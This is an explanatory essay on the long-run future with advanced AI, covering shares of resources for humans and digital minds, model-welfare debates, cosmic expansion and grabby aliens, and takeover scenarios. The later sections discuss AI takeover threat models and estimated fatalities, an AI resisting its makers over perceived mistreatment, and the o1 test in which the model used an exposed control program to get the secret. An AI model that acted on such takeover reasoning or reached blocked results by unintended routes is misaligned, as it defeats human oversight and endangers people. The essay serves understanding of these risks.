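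The timing matters even more. Today, 0.01% of the world's output is less than $2 a year per person. For that share to give everyone $100,000 a year, the economy would have to grow about 70,000-fold, which would take 16 doublings. People who agreed to C too early would starve before the economy grew enough.

### A share for humans as a group

Most theories that rank outcomes by well-being imply that it would be better to replace all humans with digital minds. Suppose the energy that supports one happy human could support ten digital minds, each 100 times as happy. Whenever a human dies, the energy could go to ten digital minds instead of a child. Each replacement would raise total and average well-being. Prioritarians, who give more weight to benefits for the worse off, would usually approve too, because the gain is so large. If this continued, humans would eventually disappear without anyone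 killing them.

A theory called group prioritarianism avoids this by giving extra weight to worse-off groups instead of individuals. It adds up the well-being within each group and then applies a function, g, that rises more and more slowly:

overall value = g(well-being of digital minds) + g(well-being of humans)

If g is a square root, the best division gives humans about 0.1% of the resources when digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and about 0.01%, as in policy C, when they are 10,000 times as efficient. If g is a logarithm, humans get half, however efficient the digital minds are.

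The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as a group and on a function that nobody knows how to choose. If there were 99 kinds of digital mind and each counted separately, the logarithm would give humans 1% instead of half. The theory can also favor giving energy to a comfortable person over giving it to thousands of digital minds that will be deleted without it. In the version that best protects humanity, a world with digital minds is neither better nor worse than one without them, so people can't use it to decide whether to create them.

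### Rules for copying and voting

Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing any restriction on digital minds by asking whether it would be fair to humans in the same position. If people could put garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes, governments would surely limit its use, because otherwise a few people making many babies could bankrupt the welfare system. If that limit would be fair, a similar limit on copying digital minds doesn't discriminate against them.

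One rule could require anyone who creates a mind to set aside enough money to support it. If a mind costs $50 a year to run and investments return 5%, the deposit would be $1,000. Another rule could require a permit to create a mind, with only a fixed number of permits available. To protect elections, a third rule could make voters share a single vote with any copies they make of themselves. A voter who made 999 copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

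Vote sharing works less well when a company trains a new mind from scratch, because there is no earlier vote to divide. The company can still fill the electorate with its supporters if every new mind gets a vote, but most of the population may end up with no say if none does. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) concludes that once anyone can mass-produce loyal minds, a country must either regulate their creation or give up one person, one vote. It suggests that illegally mass-produced copies could have less political power than other minds, to remove the incentive to make them.

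Any such rule would require governments to know what runs on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that examines a computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and keeps no other information. Governments would also have to agree on limits with one another, as with robot factories.

Guaranteed minimum shares of resources would protect people even if they became a minority. Bostrom and Shulman consider giving each person a quadrillionth of the resources civilization can reach, or giving humanity as a whole about 10%. They think the case for 10% is weaker. For 8 billion people, a quadrillionth each adds up to 0.0008%, so the 10% share is about 12,500 times as large.

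These promises are worth little if later generations of digital minds can repeal them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep them. Critics could compare this to genetically engineering children to obey their parents. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave their children's genes alone. They also think engineers could design digital minds without the inner conflict that a genetically engineered human might suffer. Even so, if a mind's makers built in its support for a law, that support is little evidence that the law is fair.

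### When digital minds are the ones who lose

Digital minds could also be crowded out. A company with a fixed number of chips earns more by running its newest model on them than an old one. If the old model is a digital mind, its successor displaces it much as newcomers can displace tenants in a village, except that the old model dies. Replacement can also be faster than among humans, because a copy of the newest model can start work at once, while a person has to grow up first. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition to cause such replacements often, so a mind that could have lived for centuries might last only months.

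Consent would not reliably protect digital minds. If one were willing to work all day for only its running costs, companies could copy it a billion times and ignore the minds that refused. Bostrom and Shulman therefore want rules against creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would say they were glad to exist. They compare the danger to factory farming, but abuse of digital minds would be harder to discover because it could happen entirely inside a computer.

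The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether digital minds would be happy overall, but leaned slightly toward yes. Some worried about suffering during training or endless dull work. Most expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could enjoy or suffer. They expected moderate public support for protecting digital minds from harm but little for giving them full civil rights.

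Some precautions would be cheap. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the final state of the most advanced AI systems, so that someone could revive them later and improve their lives. They think it might be reasonable to spend about 0.1% of a system's running costs on this. Saving a system is much cheaper than running it, but saving it helps only if someone eventually pays to run it again.

### The dispute over model welfare

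In Claude's Constitution, Anthropic says it isn't sure whether its model Claude has interests that matter morally, but considers the possibility serious enough to warrant caution. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added rules, effective November 12, about abusive behavior toward its models. The rules ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" and apply only in extreme cases, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026).

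Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks this approach is dangerous. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, argues that today's AIs are not conscious and that consciousness probably requires a living body. He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular, because Anthropic trains Claude on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, so Claude's expressions of uncertainty are no evidence of an inner life. His main fear is that an AI that believes it has rights may be impossible to control. Dastin (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness* that Suleyman nevertheless shares Anthropic's concern with managing AI safely.

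Suleyman is right that a model's statements about itself are poor evidence when its makers trained it to make them. For the same reason, if a model were trained to deny being conscious, its denials would be no evidence that it isn't. Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness in machines. Bostrom and Shulman reject the view that consciousness requires biology, and the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 70% chance that machine learning systems could in principle have experiences.

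The argument about control doesn't depend on whether models are conscious, because a model might resist its makers if it merely believed they were mistreating it. But if models are conscious, tighter control would harm them. Suleyman wants companies to keep building AI that has no feelings, which would also prevent competition with digital minds for resources. Companies can do that reliably only if they know what makes a system conscious. The experts in the survey were divided on whether people would create digital minds deliberately or by accident.

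## Expansion between the stars and other civilizations

An AI that served humanity well might settle every galaxy it could reach, since people could use the matter and energy there. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the Sun gives off enough energy in about six hours to launch self-copying probes toward all of these galaxies. The probes could reach more than 100 million galaxies at half the speed of light, and more than 4 billion at 99% of the speed of light.

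This expansion could harm civilizations that already live in those galaxies, would have arisen there later, or would otherwise have settled them, even if it harms no one on Earth. Astronomers have found no sign of any such civilizations, so estimates of the harm depend on models of how often civilizations arise and what they do next.

### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call a civilization grabby if it expands fast, lasts until another one displaces it, and visibly changes the space it holds. No civilization like ours can arise inside that space. In their model, the chance that a grabby civilization has started in a given region by time t after the Big Bang is proportional to

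(t/k)^n

as long as nobody else has taken the region first. The timescale k and the power n are two of the model's three parameters. The third is s, the speed of expansion.

The power n comes from the number of "hard steps" on the way to advanced life, each so unlikely that most planets never get past it. Doubling the available time doubles the chance of success if there is one hard step and multiplies it by 64 if there are six. If life on Earth passed e hard steps during the roughly 5.4 billion years in which the planet can support it, each step and the time left over at the end should average 5.4/(e + 1) billion years. About 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests four steps, but life appeared within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from three to 12 plausible.

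To estimate k, they assume that today is a typical date for a grabby civilization to start. The date is evidence about k even if humans never expand, just as someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high she could jump, even if she never jumped.

The estimate of how fast civilizations expand is based on the fact that we see none expanding. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light-years away. If it expands at 10% of the speed of light, we could see its changes for 9 billion years before it arrives, compared with only about 110 million years if it expands at 90%. Most observers who see no expanding civilizations therefore live in a universe where expansion is fast, probably more than half the speed of light.

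The main argument for the model is that humans seem to have appeared early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support life, and advanced life requires several hard steps, more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. Grabby civilizations would explain why humans are here already, because if they soon fill the universe, any civilization that arises on an untouched planet has to arise before then.

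On these estimates, grabby civilizations already hold 40% to 50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. For two of the scenarios that Hanson and colleagues simulated, the table shows how soon humanity's descendants would meet a grabby civilization if they expanded too.

| Chance of having met another civilization | Half the speed of light, n = 6 | Three-quarters the speed of light, n = 12 |
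|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

### Objections, and expansion that nobody can see

Humans may not be early. Small stars live the longest, but their planets face strong flares and may lose their atmospheres, so they may be unsuitable for life. Hanson and colleagues reply that it remains a puzzle why humans appeared so early unless nearly all small stars are ruled out.

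Some philosophers reject the inference from humanity's early appearance to the existence of grabby aliens. In a universe that grabby civilizations fill, almost all thinking beings live later than we do and belong to one of those civilizations. Someone who expects to be typical of all thinking beings should then be surprised to be a human in 2026, which would count against the model. Humanity's earliness supports the model only if we compare humans with young civilizations alone, and nobody has a good rule for choosing which group to compare humans with.

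Other civilizations may also be too rare to matter. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord as thinking it more likely that humans are alone in the part of the universe they can affect. If so, human expansion would harm nobody else, except civilizations that would have arisen later.

Magnus Vinding, who writes on the ethics of reducing suffering, proposes that civilizations might expand just as far without visibly changing anything. They might be hiding from enemies, studying younger civilizations, or trying to keep a huge territory from splitting into rival parts. They might also hold back, as countries do in international waters, for fear that taking too much would unite others against them. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, suggested that species which advertise themselves tend to be wiped out. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative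 Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, adds that advanced AIs may gain so little from more matter that they have no reason to take it.

The usual reply is that a single faction could stop being quiet and fill the sky with visible structures. Vinding answers that a much larger quiet majority could pursue and catch it. He also points out that quiet rulers would let young civilizations arise, so their universe would contain more observers like us than one with grabby rulers. Some theories of probability treat that as evidence for quiet rulers, but these theories are as disputed as the argument from earliness.

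*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that the empty sky is good evidence against civilizations that use the energy of whole galaxies, but much weaker evidence against quiet machines. It favors searching for faint traces and for artifacts, for example on the Moon. Such searches are worthwhile because the theory of quiet machines is otherwise very hard to test. Some versions of the theory also do not easily explain the empty sky. *Hidden universal expansion* describes civilizations that spread and then go dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. It concedes that even dormant civilizations would want machines to gather gas and keep stars from drifting out of their galaxies, which astronomers might notice.

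In Vinding's version, quiet rulers stop younger civilizations from becoming rivals. A human AI would then do little harm to others, because it would never expand far. Instead, the rulers would have crowded out humans.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Humans might also compete with one another for the galaxies. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asks who would lead a wave of settlers if nobody could enforce property rights in empty star systems. Each colony gathers resources, then launches probes to found new colonies. On average it founds

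G = R / (C · A)

R is the amount of resources available to the colony, C is the amount each probe requires, and A is the number of probes the colony must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose a colony can build 1,000 probes and one in 100 survives, so it founds ten new colonies. A rival builds 1,000 faster probes, of which only one survives. It founds just one colony, but gets there first. As long as G, the number of new colonies each colony founds, is above 1, a colony can pull ahead by founding fewer colonies in exchange for faster probes. At the frontier, G therefore falls to 1, and colonies put all the resources they can quickly use into staying ahead.

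Spending on tougher probes can become extreme. If the danger is the same on every light-year of the trip and one ordinary probe in a trillion survives, making probes twice as hard to destroy would raise the survival rate to one in a million. Settlers would then spend up to a million times as much on each tougher probe. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Settlers who fall behind try to catch up instead of staying to build lasting societies, because they descend from people who cared about the frontier.

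When two groups burn their resources to reach the same galaxy first, nobody receives what they burn, as with the factory's smoke.

Carl Shulman replied by comparing two imaginary civilizations. The Locusts care only about expanding, while the Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy lives. The Eudaimonians can race just as hard and use their galaxies for happy lives once there is nowhere left to race to. Each probe would only need an added instruction to do this, which might take up a billionth of its memory. If that slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years, which is far less than the effect of random delays along the way.

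Even a tiny handicap would be fatal in an endless race, but this race has to stop because the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies out of reach. Shulman also expects the instruction to survive the trip, because computers, unlike genes, can compare copies and correct errors. Hanson accepted that patient settlers could keep a large share of the resources the race left unburned, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

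*Space races* (Sandberg 2018) supports Shulman on the amount of waste. Sandberg's probes can fly directly to distant galaxies, so selection acts over few generations, whereas Hanson's settlers hop between nearby stars over many generations. Extra speed also takes little energy compared with the space it wins. Accelerating probes from 87% of the speed of light to the highest speed Sandberg considers takes about 100 million times as much energy, but the region settlers would have to harvest for that energy is only 464 times as wide, because volume grows with the cube of width.

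Sandberg sees more danger in using resources too early. He cites an estimate that the same resources could support 10^30 times as much computation in the far future, when the universe is colder. Settlers who fear theft might use everything now and lose nearly all of that potential computation. Hanson and the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel disputed the estimate in 2019. They argued that today's universe has plenty of places to dump the disorder that computing creates, so a civilization gains nothing by waiting.

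Shulman's argument works if the people who launch the first probes agree on what the probes should eventually do, and if settlers can defend what they claim. Otherwise, some of Hanson's picture still applies. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), he claims only that this picture has at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants.

### The space that others would have filled

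Suppose humanity's AI could settle 100 galaxies. Without it, other civilizations would eventually fill 80 of them and 20 would stay empty. Let h be the value of a galaxy in human hands, a its value in other hands, and f the fraction that others would have filled. For each galaxy, human settlement adds

h − f · a

The table sets h at 1 and f at 0.8.

| Value of a galaxy in other hands | Total without human settlement | Total with it | Difference |
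|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| 1.25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | −60 |

If human and alien use of resources are equally good, four-fifths of the apparent gain from human settlement would have happened anyway. If the apparent gain is 100, settlement itself adds only 20, while making human use 25% better would add 25. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* therefore suggests that people who care about the far future may need to worry less about whether humanity reaches the stars and more about what it would do there.

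Nobody knows f. The philosopher William MacAskill writes that one could reasonably give a 90% chance that aliens would settle the systems humans would have settled. If Ord is right that humans are probably alone, the chance is much lower. Part of the case for a high f rests on a disputed theory of choice. In a big enough universe, exact copies of a person may face the same decision and make it the same way, and the theory tells her to count their choices along with her own. More of these copies live where civilizations are common, so under this theory she should act as though most of the space will be filled anyway.

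The table also counts a galaxy taken from another civilization only as a smaller gain. For civilizations that already exist, settlement could mean losing their home. The grabby aliens model gives a rough estimate of how many there are. If one civilization in 1,000 becomes grabby, each grabby territory contains on average the birthplaces of 999 others. With six hard steps and lifetimes of a million years, fewer than one of these would still be alive when settlers arrived. With lifetimes of 100 million years, about 40 would be. Settlers could leave them alone and give up only a small part of the territory, which has at least 100,000 galaxies.

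Civilizations yet to arise could far outnumber those that exist today. If more than 99% of advanced life would otherwise appear after today, filling the universe would prevent nearly all of it. On Narveson's view, this wrongs nobody, because those beings never exist. People who count their lost lives would see this as the greatest loss of all, unless the settlers' own lives made up for it. Settlers could avoid much of the loss by sparing every planetary system where life has begun. If life had begun in one system in 1,000, they would give up 0.1% of the stars. The civilizations that arose there would still have nowhere to expand, because the systems around them would already be settled.

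Other civilizations that would have settled the same space lose the least, in the ordinary sense of loss. They keep their home and whatever they reach first, but get fewer extra galaxies. If the extra galaxies would have benefited them little, taking those galaxies would probably benefit humans little too.

### Whether human use would be better

People who share human values have some reason to prefer human settlers to alien ones. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that what people would want after careful reflection depends partly on human brains and culture, so human descendants are more likely than aliens to want it too. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humans may be unusually compassionate. He notes that another species could be kinder if it resembled bonobos, but much less kind if it resembled chimpanzees or killer whales.

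Anthony DiGiovanni also sees reasons for doubt in factory farming, genocide and humans' tendency toward planned aggression, which is unusual among primates. Tomasik adds that human-inspired computers might contain more of what people recognize as suffering, because their minds would resemble ours. A civilization with very different values might create less of what humans consider good, but also less of what they consider terrible.

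Perhaps any species has to learn to cooperate before it can travel between stars, in which case the survivors might be similarly decent. Tomasik replies that a dictatorship could also keep the peace within a species, and that loyalty within a group need not extend to outsiders.

We know of only one civilization, so these arguments can't establish much about the average one. The best reason to favor human settlement is that people today can influence what their descendants do, but not what aliens do. This helps only if they use their influence well. People are also poor judges in their own case. English colonists argued that Native Americans left land to waste and that farmers would make better use of it, and the people who would have disagreed had no part in the decision.

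### Waiting, reserves and trade

If everyone waited, they would lose almost nothing. A thousand-year delay would put fewer than one in a million reachable galaxies out of reach. If humans were going to meet another civilization in 500 million years, starting a thousand years later would move the border between them by less than a thousand light-years.

Waiting to launch can even get settlers to their destination sooner. By Sandberg's rule, a delay is worthwhile if it is shorter than L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂), where L is the distance, v₁ is the speed of a probe launched now and v₂ is the speed of a later one. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, increasing the speed from 80% to 81% of the speed of light shortens the trip by about 15 million years.

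But some groups may not wait. If all launches are visible, the group with the most resources can reach every target first, so a weaker group has a reason to launch early and in secret. Countries would have a similar reason to break a ban on robot factories, but a country that did so would stay within reach of the others. In a 1998 email exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai, Hanson explained that the resources needed to catch settlers who get ahead of the wave grow roughly exponentially with their lead. He thinks coordination is possible while the economy around Earth is still growing quickly, because later, richer expeditions can overtake early defectors, but no longer possible once that growth slows and settlers with different aims are far enough away.

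The philosopher Phil Torres has warned that space settlements too far apart for any government to police would fear and attack one another, so it would be better never to found them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls this picture largely flawed and says such warnings could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on settlement, but a weak one to delaying settlement for a thousand years to agree on rules first.

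Of the rules settlers could agree on, reserves around inhabited planets would require them to give up the least. A reserve with a radius of 1,000 light-years would spare roughly 10 million stars, about 0.01% of those in a galaxy like the Milky Way. But settlers would need to notice the inhabitants first, and a reserve that small would protect a young civilization's home without giving it a fair share of the galaxy.

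Civilizations that meet as equals could trade. Sandberg expects borders to hold because defenders could destroy their resources before an invader could take them. Shipping goods between galaxies would rarely be worthwhile, but each side could agree to change how it treats its own territory. Suppose humans want no one to suffer anywhere, and their neighbors want some stars left in their natural state. Each could do what the other wants while giving up little. Verifying that the other side had kept the agreement would be harder, because a message could take hundreds of millions of years to cross a large territory and return. A civilization that had already lost its galaxies could not make such a trade because it would have nothing to offer.

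Any restraint would probably have to be built into the machines from the start. In 2000, the programmer Hal Finney asked Hanson whether the first settlers could prevent a destructive race by locking certain principles into their daughter colonies. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests giving early AIs an active wish not to colonize space, which people could remove later if the AIs still accepted correction. The proposal is meant to limit the harm a malign AI could do to the rest of the universe, but it would also stop a benign one from launching probes for its owners before anyone else had a say.

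## Whether Earth keeps its sunlight: benign and malign takeoff compared

An AI that expands into space would reach the Sun long before any other star. Suppose a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors. It could leave a gap so that light still reached the Earth, or close the gap and collect a little more energy. If it closed the gap, crops and forests would die. Machines that used the energy near the Sun would give it off again as infrared, which might keep the Earth warm but couldn't keep plants alive.

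Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would sacrifice very little energy, and everyone alive depends on that light. A simple way to compare malign and benign AI is therefore to ask whether each would leave the gap open.

### What the gap costs

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a tiny disk. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disk divided by the area of a sphere as large as the Earth's orbit:

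share = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometers, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometers. The share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

Some people who want to build AI as fast as possible say that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed in 2024. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of the roughly $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH, was $77, but Arnault wouldn't send $77 to a stranger who asked for it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that didn't care about people would likewise not give up even this much sunlight for them.

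Critics pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, over a million times the $77 in Yudkowsky's comparison. Yudkowsky replied that rich people give to causes they have chosen, and that he meant the comparison to refute only the argument from the size of the solar system. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted it, but so could someone far less rich. If engineers could make an AI care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large for the AI to provide for them. Eight billion human bodies use about 800 billion watts, five millionths of the power in the sunlight that reaches Earth.

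He is right on that narrow point. But humanity isn't much like a stranger writing to a billionaire, because only one species built the AI. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders answer that earlier AI systems could also claim to be its creators, and that the resources required would add up if each of them wanted an Earth too.

The danger also depends on AIs wanting so much energy. Yudkowsky says that if an AI ran off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that keeps trying. When OpenAI tested whether its model o1 could break into a computer, a fault in the test kept the target from starting. The model searched the network, found a control program that someone had left open, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed out the secret o1 was supposed to steal. This shows persistence at an assigned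 task, which is different from wanting all of the Sun's energy. But if there are many superintelligences, the danger requires only one that wants that much.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill people

Nate Soares, the institute's president, argues more generally in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI can use both the Sun and the Earth. It would burn the forests if they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square meter of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on it. If that figure is right, burning every living thing on Earth would yield less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second.

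Soares also thinks an AI might kill people to protect itself, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another that might be a serious rival. Killing everyone could be easier than watching everyone. Carl Shulman replied that watching everyone would take few resources too, since several superintelligent guards for each person would use little energy compared with what the person's body needs.

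People keep some horses because they like them, and Soares agrees that an AI that enjoyed having people around would spare humans. But he believes making an AI care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano disagreed in a reply to Soares. He estimated that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for sparing people would outweigh the gain. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things most of them barely care about, such as preserving obscure species or respecting gods they don't believe in.

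Christiano uses "kindness" to mean spending some resources on helping weaker beings get what they want. Humans are the only intelligent species anyone has been able to check for it, and he thinks they would spend well over a millionth of their resources this way. Kindness on this scale uses so few resources that evolution and training exert little pressure to remove it. AI models also learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well.

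Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents: our ancestors had to trade favors, lived among relatives, and predicted other people's behavior by imagining being in their place. An AI, he argues, would have a different history. Christiano answers that if many separate causes made humans kind, other minds probably have some causes of kindness too. Both are guessing about how minds develop, but a long list of causes seems to favor Christiano.

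Soares also objects that an AI might care about people in a way that doesn't keep them alive, and this objection is harder to answer. Someone who loves a forest may also hate how much its animals suffer, and with enough power might redesign them until they were hardly the same animals. An AI that cared about people in this way might replace them with something it considered an improvement. Christiano's argument makes it likely that an AI would care about something related to humans, but gives much less reason to think that people would recognize the result as kindness.

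Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He considered indifference a less likely cause than war between AIs, threats and violence during the takeover, or an AI having a particular use for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data center.

### Whether anyone could pay for the sunlight

To buy their sunlight from a superintelligence with their work, people would have to produce more value than the digital minds that the same light could run. The sunlight that reaches Earth could run about a million of these minds for every person alive, even if each used as much energy as a human brain. Comparative advantage doesn't help, because the AI gives up the sunlight whether or not people do something useful with it.

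An AI that expects to meet aliens who care about creatures like us could keep people alive, or store scans of their brains, and trade them later. It might also spare people to show other AIs that it can be trusted.

Christiano suggests a stranger kind of trade, in which humans, if they stayed in control, would put young AIs into simulated worlds where the AIs seemed to have won, and reward the ones that treated people well. An AI that really had won couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a test. Suppose it thought there was a 1% chance that it was, and that it would get a millionth of the universe for passing. Its expected reward would be ten billionths of the universe, more than the one billionth it would give up by treating people well.

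Soares doesn't rule out aliens buying people's brain scans, but he thinks most people who ask why an AI would kill them are not hoping for that. These trades also depend on how an AI would reason about copies, simulations and beings it may never meet, which nobody knows. The possibility of such trades is a reason to doubt that extinction is certain, but relying on them would be a poor plan for avoiding it.

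### Why sparing people costs more at first

A gap in the finished swarm would help people only if they survived the years in which the AI builds its industry, probably starting on Earth. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important and more plausible danger than the swarm. If energy use doubled every year, the damage could be severe within a decade or two.

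Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month. With a month's delay, the AI would lose fewer than one in 12 billion reachable galaxies, which would matter very little to a patient AI with no rivals.

An AI would lose far more by delaying to protect people if it were racing another AI. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries and double them every month until they have claimed everything. If one of them waits a month, it ends up with a third of the total instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have had, while a lone AI would lose less than a billionth from the same delay.

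Greenblatt also points out that an AI could spare people without sparing the Earth. It could put them in shelters while it boiled the oceans, which would take fewer resources than keeping the planet livable. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take even fewer, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that cared very little about people might choose the option that used the least, so people could survive but lose their sunlight.

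Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would care at least slightly about keeping people alive, or have some outside reason to. He gives a 20% chance that this wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was in a race, or never got around to such a minor goal. That leaves about a 70% chance that slight concern would keep people alive through the industrial expansion. After adding the people who might die in the takeover itself, he expects about half of humanity to die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader agreed with much of the reasoning but gave only a 10% to 15% chance that the AI would care at all. Such a large gap despite that agreement suggests that the numbers are mostly intuition.

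### What people would do with the Sun

A benign superintelligence would face the same choice on behalf of its owners. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, expects someone to turn at least half of the Sun into machines within the next 10,000 years, and thinks this is a cautious estimate. A computer's energy, including the energy in its mass, limits how fast it can calculate, and the Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light-years. Rival groups would hurry to use the Sun before the others did. A united civilization could wait, but Taylor thinks it would probably go ahead too, since it could turn the machines into something else later.

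Some readers doubted the timetable. By one estimate, pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take about as much energy as it gives off in 20 million years. The Sun's heat could supply half of that, but finishing in 10,000 years would still require about a thousand times its present power output. This is a good reason to expect the Sun to last longer, but a swarm could still block Earth's sunlight without removing anything from the Sun.

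Other readers expected voters to refuse. Most people want to live on Earth in their own bodies and raise children there, and groups that keep wanting this will probably have the most descendants on Earth. These people could let industry use other stars, or a thousandth of the Sun's output, without noticing any difference on Earth. Taylor's defenders replied that a lamp using less than a billionth of the Sun's output could give Earth light that looked and felt the same. They added that majorities have often opposed things that turned out well, such as denser housing.

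The argument that voters would protect Earth's sunlight is more convincing here, because people who vote against data centers in their towns are unlikely to vote for replacing the Sun. But they would need a government that could stop whoever was building the swarm. If countries were racing to claim the solar system, each would have the same reason not to wait as an AI in such a race.

Some human values would also favor taking Earth's sunlight. An AI perfectly aligned with a strict utilitarian might use it to run a million happy digital minds for each person on Earth. This benign AI would be no better than an indifferent one for anyone but its owner.

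### Whether aligned AI would be good

Most owners are not strict utilitarians. Matthew Barnett, who made the case that AI could push wages below subsistence, argues that people would use aligned AI mainly to increase their own consumption. A typical American household spends about 3.1% of its budget on gifts and charity, and most of the rest on itself. People today are much richer than their ancestors, but Barnett sees no clear sign that they are more generous. He expects aligned AIs to be like law-abiding servants who do what their employers want.

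The owners would protect Earth's sunlight out of self-interest as long as they lived on Earth or had friends there. Even if they all moved away, 3.1% is almost 70 million times the share of sunlight given up by leaving the gap.

Barnett is more worried about beings that people could protect only by giving up something they want. Many people dislike how farmers treat animals, but keep eating meat because they would miss it. If AIs that can suffer turn out to be more productive than AIs that can't, owners might accept that suffering too. He is therefore unsure whether solving alignment would be good overall, though he thinks unaligned AIs could well have goals that people would find even worse.

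One reply is that selfish desires are easy to satisfy, so once people were rich enough, most of the remaining resources might go to moral goals. Barnett doubts that people run out of selfish things to want. Nobody has ever been rich enough to test this, but the value of a benign takeoff depends heavily on who is right. The owners would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight, so doing so would be little evidence of how they would treat animals or digital minds.

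### A comfortable life with a tiny share

People could also lose control of AI and still live well. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, calls this permanent disempowerment and considers it the most likely result if companies keep developing AI as they do now. In one discussion, he gave humanity about a 2% chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20% chance of extinction and perhaps a 1% chance of something worse. That leaves a little over 75% for survival with a tiny share of the universe.

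Nesov thinks life with that share could be very good. Farmed animals suffer because people profit from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no reason to make them miserable. If it cared enough to keep them, it could also give them excellent medicine and government with almost no extra resources. The sunlight reaching Earth comes to about 22 million watts per person, thousands of times what people use now.

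People would lose the chance to become more than that. Someone who wanted to live for a trillion years, or to grow into a mind as capable as the AI, would need matter and energy that the AI had already taken. Nobody could take those resources back, because the AI would be far stronger.

Humanity's survival might not help anyone now alive. Nesov notes that a very stingy AI could keep human DNA and a record of the internet, let everyone die, and recreate humanity when convenient.

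He concludes that people should wait. If they spent 1,000 years learning how to build a superintelligence that shared their values, they would lose almost no galaxies, but if they rushed a careless project to completion in ten years, they could lose nearly all of them. Delay would hurt people alive now who hope AI will cure their diseases, so they have a reason to hurry, though a failed attempt could kill them sooner.

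To someone without power, permanent disempowerment by an AI may look much like a benign outcome in which a few human owners control everything. Human owners have friends and families among the public, which makes them safer to depend on than an AI, but they can be cruel in ways that an AI with no interest in people would not be.

### Whose values should steer the future

Yudkowsky has argued that nearly all futures without human values would be worthless, because losing even one important part of those values could be enough to make a future worthless. A mind that never got bored, for example, might repeat the single best experience forever. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether this argument proves too much, since people's values also differ from one another, and small differences could matter a great deal if someone had the power to rearrange whole galaxies.

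Two people might both want to reduce suffering, while only one of them also wants as much happiness as possible. On Earth they would support the same hospitals. If each controlled a galaxy, the one who wants more happiness would fill it with happy minds, while the other might prefer it empty. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a universe that repeats the best experience forever. On Yudkowsky's view, that would make them about as dangerous as a paperclip-making AI.

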